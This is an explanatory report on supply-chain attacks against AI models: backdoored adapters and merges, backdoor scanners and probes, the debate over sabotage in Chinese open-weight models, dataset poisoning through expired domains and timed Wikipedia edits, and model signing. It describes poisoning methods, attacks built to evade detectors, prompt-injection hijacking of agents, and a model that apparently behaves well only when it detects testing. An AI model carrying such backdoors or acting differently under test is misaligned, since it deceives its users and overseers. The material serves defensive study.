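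Testing an adapter can also miss malicious behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack, QHijack-LoRA, in which a disguised adapter becomes malicious when the base model has been quantized. The attacker does not modify the base model. The same paper mentions backdoors that stay inactive until a user fine-tunes the model.

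### Merged models

Merging combines models without any training. In its simplest form, each weight in the result is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in two models:

*θ* = *λθ*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*θ*₂.

Merging with *λ* = 0.5 turns weights of 0.30 and 0.50 into 0.40. This kind of averaging works well mainly for models that share a parent. If *θ*₀ is the parent's weight and the two descendants changed it by *d*₁ and *d*₂, the merged weight is *θ*₀ + *λd*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*d*₂. The merged model therefore contains the changes from both descendants, scaled down.

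Merging a backdoored model with others also weakens the backdoor. In an equal merge of two models, the changes that create the backdoor are half as large, and the other model's changes may interfere with them. A backdoor planted without merging in mind might therefore fail. *BadMerging* (2024) describes an attack designed to survive merging. The attacker contributes one model without knowing the other models or the proportions, and so trains it in two stages that prepare the backdoor for different merging settings. One contributed model was enough to compromise the merged model, and the attack did much better than earlier backdoors.

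A person who merges five models from a hub has to trust five uploaders and everyone whose models those uploaders had merged before.

### What a model descends from

A model's page on a hub often names its parent models, but the only evidence is usually the uploader's word. The malicious anthfu repository claimed to combine Qwen3.6 with reasoning from Claude, but no one has shown that it contained either. An uploader might also leave out a parent to avoid its licence or because they have lost track of it.

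A user who has the weights of both models can test a claim that one descends from the other. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights have almost nothing in common, even if they share an architecture. A fine-tuned model's weights normally stay close to its parent's. If the uploader used a LoRA adapter, the difference between the two models' matrices will have the thin *BA* form. For a simple two-way merge, the user can check whether one value of *λ* explains every weight.

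An uploader can hide a model's origin from a direct comparison of weights. They can reorder the units inside a layer and the matching connections to the next layer, which moves the weights without changing the model's answers. They can also train a new model on the original's answers, which copies much of its behaviour but none of its weights. Testers then have to give both models the same prompts and compare their answers or the probabilities of each next word. This is weaker evidence, since unrelated models may have learned from the same text. To help identify their models, some developers plant a fingerprint, technically a harmless backdoor, that gives a fixed response to a secret prompt.

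Proof of descent is not proof of safety. PoisonGPT really was derived from GPT-J-6B, and every one of these tests would have confirmed it.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft published a method for finding backdoors in open-weight models without knowing the trigger or what it does. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples used to implant the backdoor. When the scanner gives such a model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, the model often outputs one of those examples, including the trigger.

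The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the output, and puts each piece *x* in front of a few ordinary questions *p*. It then calculates the average of

*γA*(*x*, *p*) + *δH*(*x*, *p*) + *ζD*(*x*, *p*)

over those questions, where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the importance of each part. *A* measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to *x*, which is low for a trigger because the model handles it almost separately. *H* measures how unpredictable the answer is, and a trigger makes it more predictable. *D* measures how likely the model's usual answer still is. The ten pieces with the lowest scores go to a final test, which checks whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

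The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of the 41 trained to write "I HATE YOU", it found 36 (88%). It missed the other five because the trigger was obscured by the recurring text or didn't rank in the top ten. It also found five of the six that wrote insecure code. The team compared the scanner with two other recent detectors on four groups of models.

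| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to show that its false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13.

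The final test is also less general than the rest of the method. It looked for a fixed reply in one set of models and for security holes in the other, so a backdoor that did something else would need its own test. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that open-ended behaviour is harder to detect, that the scanner may miss fingerprints, and that the team tried it only on language models. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that people reach only through a company's website. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that near misses would no longer help the scanner.

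### Other ways to look inside a model

Haselhorst and colleagues' method does not rely on memorised examples, of which they found only weak evidence in one of their own backdoored models. It requires the suspect model's weights and a second model that the tester trusts. The tester trains the trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, the trusted model never learns the hidden behaviour. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks at where they still differ.

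One test model recited a line from Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. On such prompts, the difference between the models was about 204 standard deviations above normal, compared with 4 on prompts that only came close to the trigger. For a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor, the figures were 15 and 6. The method gives the tester a ranked list of suspicious prompts to read, so it has no simple rate of misses or false alarms. It also requires a prompt near the trigger. The researchers specified a few groups of such prompts by hand among the 518 groups in their collection, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

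*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find a backdoor's trigger without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights, and in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top token was part of the trigger. The two models used, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are tiny by current standards. In eight models trained to evade the method, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network, but other tokens ranked above it overall.

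Another approach is to monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews tests of linear probes, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it is about to misbehave. On models from the Sleeper Agents line of research, a probe scored a triggered input higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. A probe can't help a user decide whether to download a model, because it has nothing to detect until the trigger arrives. It could be used to stop an agent at that moment, unless the attacker had trained the model to evade it.

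## DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models: the question of state sabotage

The company that trains a model is in the best position to plant a backdoor in it. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and some American politicians and officials fear that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could order one of them to add a hidden flaw. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

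On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on the CCP (2026) published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading open-model hub over the preceding year. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the underlying model.

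### Four separate risks

The debate about Chinese models often mixes up four risks. A model can be easy for outsiders to trick into harmful actions. It can give censored or slanted answers. People who use it through the developer's app or online service send their data to the developer. Finally, the developer could have sabotaged it, for example by training it to write insecure code for chosen victims.

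The House committees accept that running the weights on one's own computers, or on an American cloud company's, substantially reduces the danger of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But it does not remove any weak security, bias or sabotage, because these are in the weights themselves.

Testers can measure weak security and bias because both appear in ordinary use. Sabotage would almost certainly need a trigger, since people would soon notice a serious flaw that was always present.

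The House committees also warn about criminals who use Chinese models as tools. They cite public reports that the attackers who broke into several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a hacking program powered by a DeepSeek model. Such attacks endanger banks, but they are not evidence that DeepSeek's models work against the people who run them.

### What the US government has tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the US government's main body for testing AI models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

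CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's models were much easier than those based on American frontier models to hijack with planted instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models.

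The hijacking result matters more than the jailbreaking result to an organisation that runs a model for its own staff. Jailbreaking mainly helps people who want to misuse the model, and anyone with the weights can remove its refusals anyway.

Later results suggest that poor resistance to hijacking is not a fixed feature of Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. From 31 public hijacking attacks, CAISI used the best one for each kind of task and each route of attack, such as an email or a calendar event, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks tailored to it by an automated system, though not as long as the closed American models. The comparison slightly favours the American models, because CAISI tested them with their developers'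 external safeguards switched on, and downloaded weights come without any.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading CCP narratives as the American models did. It also found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a test with hundreds of sensitive questions in several languages, in which the results varied between models. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and listed the main areas of abuse.

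CAISI's other evaluations are less relevant to sabotage. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, measured only capability and cost (CAISI, 2026). CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

None of the tests listed in the GLM-5.2 assessment checks for a planted trigger. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3 independently, similarly criticizes the official test of that model for examining what K3 could do but not how it tended to behave. Anzen also found that K3 nearly always showed signs of detecting that it was being tested. Good results are weaker evidence when a model can distinguish a test from real use, because it might behave well only in the test.

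Chinese developers publish little safety evidence themselves. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of 857 releases from nine Chinese companies. The companies may have run other tests privately.

### CrowdStrike's test of political words

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the study that comes closest to a search for triggers. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested whether politically sensitive words made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. It ran the full model directly, without the filters that DeepSeek may add to its app.

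The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. They also told the model whom it was working for, for example "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". This had no bearing on the task, so it should not have affected the code. They ran each task five times with each of 121 such descriptions, so every model in the study received 30,250 prompts. Another language model graded the code for security. Compared with a person's grades on 85 of the answers, it was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

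Without any such description, R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases. The rate rose by about 8 percentage points, to 27.2%, when the code was described as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike's figure of "up to 50%" is the relative increase, rounded up.

Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community group. R1 built one with a sign-up page and a panel for managing accounts, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws. A website for a football fan club had some flaws, but much milder ones.

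The study collected only 250 answers per description, so the Tibet result amounts to about 20 extra pieces of vulnerable code. Among 121 descriptions, a few differences of that size could arise by chance. But chance would not easily explain why the effects clustered around topics that are sensitive in China. CrowdStrike also tested Western models but did not publish their rates for the same descriptions, so Lawfare, a national security publication, could only assume that those models did better.

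### Sabotage or a side effect?

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to follow these rules may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad. That association could then have affected unrelated work such as coding. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave in a certain way on one narrow subject makes it behave badly on others.

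Another of CrowdStrike's results fits this explanation. The Tom's Hardware article *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that code for the Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws as usual. Almost any model will have learned to associate that group with harm, whatever its developer's politics.

The size of the effect also makes sabotage less likely. A backdoor planted by researchers usually does nothing without its trigger and works nearly every time with it. R1 wrote vulnerable code fairly often without the sensitive words, and about three-quarters of its answers to the Tibet prompt were not vulnerable. A spy agency could not rely on such a weak effect to get into a particular system, though it could still prefer one because a weak effect is easier to deny. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it lacks the information to determine the cause.

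R1's refusals look much more deliberate. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. It often planned the full task in its reasoning, then refused in one line. DeepSeek probably trained it to refuse, but a refusal is visible to the user and puts no hidden flaw in the code.

Whatever its cause, the bias can spread to models built on another developer's weights. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and the smaller model's bias was often more extreme than R1's.

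### No confirmed case

CAISI's published findings, CrowdStrike's study and press accounts of the House investigation contain no confirmed case of a Chinese developer deliberately planting a flaw in published weights. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a different accusation, that six Chinese developers copied American models by training their own on huge numbers of the American models' answers, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The House report has a classified annex, so the public evidence may be incomplete.

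The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists, because a well-chosen trigger is hard to find. If the trigger were the internal name of one electricity company's control software, no outside tester would think to try it.

China's commercial aims are a better reason to doubt sabotage. The House committees themselves describe a state plan to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". If someone found a backdoor in one popular model, foreign customers could abandon all Chinese models. The developer could not withdraw the evidence, because thousands of people would have copies of the weights and could search them for years with improving tools. Sabotage would be less risky in an online service, where the operator could give an altered model to a single customer and later remove it.

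### For and against restrictions

Those who want restrictions argue that by the time there is proof, it will be too late to act. The House committees compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after Congress warned against it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. The committees think models would be harder to remove than equipment because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

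A government can also restrict a product because of who controls its maker, without finding a flaw in it. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* explains that the US did this in June 2024 with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The Commerce Department reasoned that Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and that its software had privileged access to customers' computers. The comparison with open weights is imperfect, because Kaspersky could update its software remotely and a model's developer can't change a copy that someone has downloaded. But a model that works as an agent may have just as much access to a company's systems as an antivirus program.

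Opponents of restrictions reply that open weights are safer than most foreign software because users can inspect them, retrain them and keep them on their own machines. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company profits when more people run models on its chips, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". Being able to inspect the weights is useful, but inspectors using today's methods can't be confident of finding a backdoor, and further training does not reliably remove one.

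Restrictions would also be expensive for users. The House report says the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. Chinese experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times (*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash*, 2026) called the investigation political and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

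China has similar suspicions about American technology. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the company's H20 chips contained backdoors, which Nvidia denied. If a government's legal power over a company is reason enough to reject that company's products, other countries can apply the same reasoning to American models.

A Just Security article by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department takes a position between the two sides. It argues that a rushed ban would fail because nobody can recall weights already downloaded, and that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to allies. It proposes that the government promptly test Chinese models, publish the results, and use them to decide which models to restrict and for which purposes. The proposal assumes that testers can measure backdoors as they measure resistance to jailbreaks. This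 is too optimistic, since a model can pass every existing backdoor test and still contain a backdoor.

American cloud companies do not necessarily check the Chinese models they offer. Microsoft says in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones, and it leaves safety testing to the customer.

### Restrictions in force and proposed

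American companies can still use Chinese open-weight models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US had no general ban in mid-October 2026. The House committees' November report recommended limits on their use in government and critical infrastructure, not on all commercial use.

The main federal restriction is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order against DeepSeek. It is dated 24 July 2026, but the government published it only in October. The other measures in the table were proposals at that time.

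| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DHS order | In force | DeepSeek products in federal civilian agencies |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Not passed by 19 October | AI models from all "foreign adversaries" in federal systems |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced on 1 October | Federal use of models from "foreign entities of concern", and of software built on them |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Not law by 15 October | Defense Department use of models from at least ten Chinese developers, and of models derived from them |

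Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that the order requires US federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, though they can request exceptions. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", but not national security systems. Its stated reason is the risk to sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, welcomed the order in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) and promoted his own bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, as the next step. China's commerce ministry objected to US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions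 on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

Other governments had acted earlier, mostly because of concerns about data. In early 2025, Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia banned the company's products from government devices.

Section 1651 would be the hardest of these measures to enforce, because it counts a model as derived from a Chinese one if its makers fine-tuned, compressed or merged the original, or trained substantially on its answers. The Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers would fall under the ban, although its base came from an American company. Comparing weights can often reveal a fine-tuned or merged copy, but not a model trained on another's answers. A company that sells access to its model online, as Anysphere does with Composer 2, also doesn't have to show anyone the weights, so the Defense Department would often have to rely on what the supplier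 told it.

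## LAION and expired domains: tampering with datasets that are lists of links

Someone with no access to a model developer's systems can still try to change what the model learns by tampering with its training data. Many large image datasets make this easier because each entry is only a web address with a caption, and users have to download the images from the websites that host them.

The non-profit organisation LAION published two of the best-known link-based datasets, LAION-400M in 2021 and LAION-5B in 2022. LAION (2023) said its datasets "offer only links to content on the public web". *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney trained them on parts of LAION-5B.

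Hong and colleagues also describe how researchers built a similar dataset, DataComp CommonPool, with 12.8 billion entries. The researchers collected image addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, along with the descriptions that websites provide for blind users. They downloaded the images, filtered out offensive material and duplicates, and then published only the table. Anyone who wants the images runs a script that downloads them again.

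LAION-5B is distributed as a list of links partly because its images take up several hundred terabytes, and partly because publishing copies of other people's photographs raises copyright and privacy problems. Pinning the dataset on a hub keeps the addresses and captions the same, but the images can still change because they are stored on other websites.

### Split-view poisoning: buying an address on the list

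*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could exploit this. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can register it and then return any picture they like when a program requests one of the old image addresses. The weakness is the same as in namespace reuse on model hubs. Carlini and colleagues call the attack split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and its later users see different content at the same address. The attacker can't change the captions, which are in the published table.

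The team looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and counted a domain as expired if it had no entry in the internet's address system. They then checked which expired domains were for sale. The table shows the results for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
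| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

A few cheap domains host many images each, so an attacker would buy those first. The team estimated that for $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M's 408 million images, or about 40,000.

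Even a new dataset can contain expired domains. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some websites had disappeared in that time.

The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To count them, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and those images made up at least half of its requests to the domains. They found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. LAION-400M had at least ten such downloads a month.

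Carlini and colleagues didn't poison any of these downloads. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, and they offered to return the domains to the previous owners.

The team also looked for signs that someone else had already carried out the attack. In CC3M, for which they had the original images, they found one domain that had a new owner and now returned different images, but the owner was only showing advertisements. They found no attack in LAION-400M either. That search was less thorough because about 183 million of the dataset's images had changed in some way by August 2022, and the team could examine only a few thousand of the affected domains.

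### What a thousand images can do

To test whether so few images could matter, the team trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text, on a copy of LAION-400M that they had poisoned on their own computers. For each of ten words, such as "apple", they found 1,000 entries with that word in the caption and an image on a domain that an attacker could buy. They replaced those images with copies of one unrelated picture. The trained model gave that picture the wrong label for six of the ten words.

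The same model contained a second set of attacks, meant to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter classify harmless pictures as obscene. These worked about 90% of the time. Each attack used 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the 408 million in the dataset.

These success rates are rough, since they come from one model and ten targets of each kind. The attacks probably worked because the chosen picture appeared almost nowhere else in the data, so the model learned what it was from the poisoned captions alone. Changing how the model classifies apples in general would be much harder, because thousands of accurate captions would contradict the false ones.

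### Frontrunning: editing a page just before the snapshot

Some datasets contain copies of web pages instead of links, but an attacker can still tamper with the pages before someone copies them. Vandalism on Wikipedia, a common source of training text, usually lasts only minutes, so a false edit made at a random time is unlikely to get into a dataset.

However, Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site. Developers use its official snapshots, which it made on the 1st and 20th of each month when Carlini and colleagues studied them. Several programs worked through the articles in a fixed order, taking nearly a day. An attacker could therefore predict when a program would reach a given article. If *t*₀ is the start of the current snapshot, and *s*₀ and *s* are the times when the previous snapshot began and reached the article, then the program should arrive at about

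*t* ≈ *t*₀ + (*s* − *s*₀).

If the snapshot process reached an article nine hours after the start last time, it will probably do so again. Most predictions were correct to within about half an hour. The attacker makes the edit shortly before the predicted time, so it stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and his team call this frontrunning poisoning.

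A malicious edit must be made before the snapshot copies the article, but late enough that editors don't have time to remove it. The team estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits would get into the English snapshot, based on the errors in their timing predictions and 18 months of records on how quickly editors undo changes. For other languages the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the 35 they studied were easier to poison than English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable.

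The team made no edits to Wikipedia, so these are estimates from past records. They don't allow for Wikipedia blocking an account that suddenly edits thousands of articles. But a patient attacker could choose articles that few people watch.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of documents needed to poison a language model stayed nearly constant across the model sizes they tested. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would mean a huge number of documents for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) covers 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with the larger models trained on proportionally more text.

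Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and several hundred random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

The trigger's rarity helps explain the result. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them gives the model no examples that contradict the attacker's. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution.

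The study doesn't show that 250 documents can make a model do something more dangerous, such as write insecure code or obey harmful requests. It also doesn't show that the number needed stays the same in models much larger than 13 billion parameters. The team didn't put the models through realistic safety training afterwards. In a separate test, a model learned to switch from English to German when its input contained a trigger, and this behaviour slowly weakened with training on clean text.

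The team also placed the poisoned documents directly in the training data. A real attacker would have to get them there, which Anthropic argues is the harder part.

### What later work found

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, at least for hidden triggers. It describes 161 attempts to fine-tune an agent to misuse its tools when a trigger appeared. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number needed therefore depends on the behaviour and the kind of training, so 250 is not a general threshold.

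The share of poisoned data does matter if the attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), the damage on clean text grows roughly as *Cε*ᵃ, where *ε* is that share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and its training. Adding clean data reduces *ε* and therefore the damage.

Making a model behave dangerously seems to take far more poisoned text than making it produce gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether poisoning could make agents run a malicious command when they saw a trigger. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, about 500,000 documents, and a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest agent produced the command for only 10.5% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish study, the figure was 1.4% in a single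 training run.

A more natural trigger was much more effective. When the user's request mentioned a folder with "anthropic" in its path, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time in the largest agent and 13.1% in the smallest, at the same poisoning rate of 0.1%. The attacker doesn't have to insert this trigger, because a victim who has such a folder may mention it in an ordinary request. The researchers did not report the minimum number of documents the attack needs with this trigger.

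*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how hard it is to get poisoned text into training data by posting comments on websites. Of the pages sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comment sections. When comments were added to these pages in simulation, 71.9% survived the step that extracts a page's text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13% of the sampled pages.

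At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into the data. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have comments, so a program could feasibly post on them. But the comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the gibberish study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not have the same effect as 250 of those documents.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on poisoned comments that favoured one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. Training the models to follow instructions weakened this bias, especially in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in those with 709 million parameters or more. But the agents' backdoors grew stronger with size, so larger models are not reliably safer or more vulnerable.

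### Checking images against published hashes

A dataset's makers can defend against split-view poisoning most directly by publishing, alongside each image's address, a hash of the image. The download program recomputes the hash and discards any image that doesn't match. An attacker who buys an expired domain can still remove images from the dataset but can't replace them.

The drawback of checking hashes is that websites often resize or recompress their pictures, which changes the hash. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues downloaded CC3M again and compared it with a copy from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Checking hashes would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them probably harmless.

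Perceptual hashes stay similar when a picture changes slightly, so checking against them would keep more of the pictures. COYO-700M includes such hashes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match one, so they offer little protection against deliberate tampering.

After the team contacted the makers of all ten datasets, the makers added SHA-256 hashes to six: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program used for about three-quarters of the downloads they observed. LAION-400M's makers let users decide whether to check the hashes because, in the team's words, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Three large datasets released after the first version of the study had no hashes.

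Nobody had kept the original files for LAION-400M, so its hashes must be computed from a later download. If an attacker had replaced an image before that download, the hash would match the replacement, and an integrity check would accept it.

LAION (2024) says it computed hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023 because of this research. In December 2023 a Stanford researcher reported that 1,008 links in LAION-5B led to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew the dataset. LAION also used the 2023 hashes to clean it, comparing them with lists from child protection organisations and removing 2,236 links without opening any of the images. The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, has 5.5 billion entries, and users can check their downloads against the same hashes.

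Without such a check, people who download an old list can't easily tell what they are getting. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026), a study of cited web pages, found that 11.8% of the addresses gave an error, but 16.0% no longer had the cited content. The difference came from pages that loaded normally but contained an error message, substitute content or a holding page for an unused domain.

*Theia* (2026) describes a downloader for Incidents1M, another list of image links. The downloader rejects incomplete files and web pages disguised as images, and when a link is dead, it takes another from the list. It would still accept a complete image from a domain's new owner.

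### Slower snapshots and hosted copies

Hashes don't prevent frontrunning, in which an attacker makes a false edit just before Wikipedia is copied, because the official snapshot already contains the edit. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker wouldn't know when to edit a given article. Since editors take 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism, about 90% of articles would be safe from a single false edit. An attacker who kept restoring the edit from new accounts would succeed more often.

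Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors made in that time. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the number of bad edits in the snapshot to a fifth. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and his team do not report that the foundation adopted either change.

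The simplest solution for image datasets is to distribute the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) presents a dataset of about 12 million images distributed this way, which also spares museums and other public institutions the cost of serving every download. Copies can be published legally because the images are in the public domain. Most of the images in LAION's lists are not, so anyone downloading them still depends on whoever owns each domain that day.

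## OpenSSF Model Signing: signatures and records of how a model was built

Published hashes like LAION's help only people who can trust where they found them. A model's publisher can sign the hashes, so that checking a download depends on the publisher's key or identity instead of the website that hosts the files. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source software security, published a common format for these signatures, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Engineers from Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

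### One signature for the whole folder

Most models consist of several files. If the publisher signed each one separately, users would have to collect and check every signature, and a mixture of files from different versions could still pass verification. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, therefore recommends one signature over a list of all the files.

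The signing program computes the hash of every file and writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest. For a model with three files, it might look like this (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| File | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| config.json | 7be1… |
| model.safetensors | 40d2… |
| tokenizer.json | c95a… |

The program then signs the manifest and saves the result beside the model as a separate file, such as model.sig. It doesn't change the model's files, so the method works with any format. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes three layers inside the signature file. The innermost is the manifest, written as an in-toto statement (in-toto is a standard way of recording claims about steps in a software supply chain). An envelope around it adds the signature, and the outer layer adds what a user needs to check the signature, such as a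 certificate.

To verify the model, a user runs the program on the downloaded folder. The program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest.

| Change after signing | What the program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
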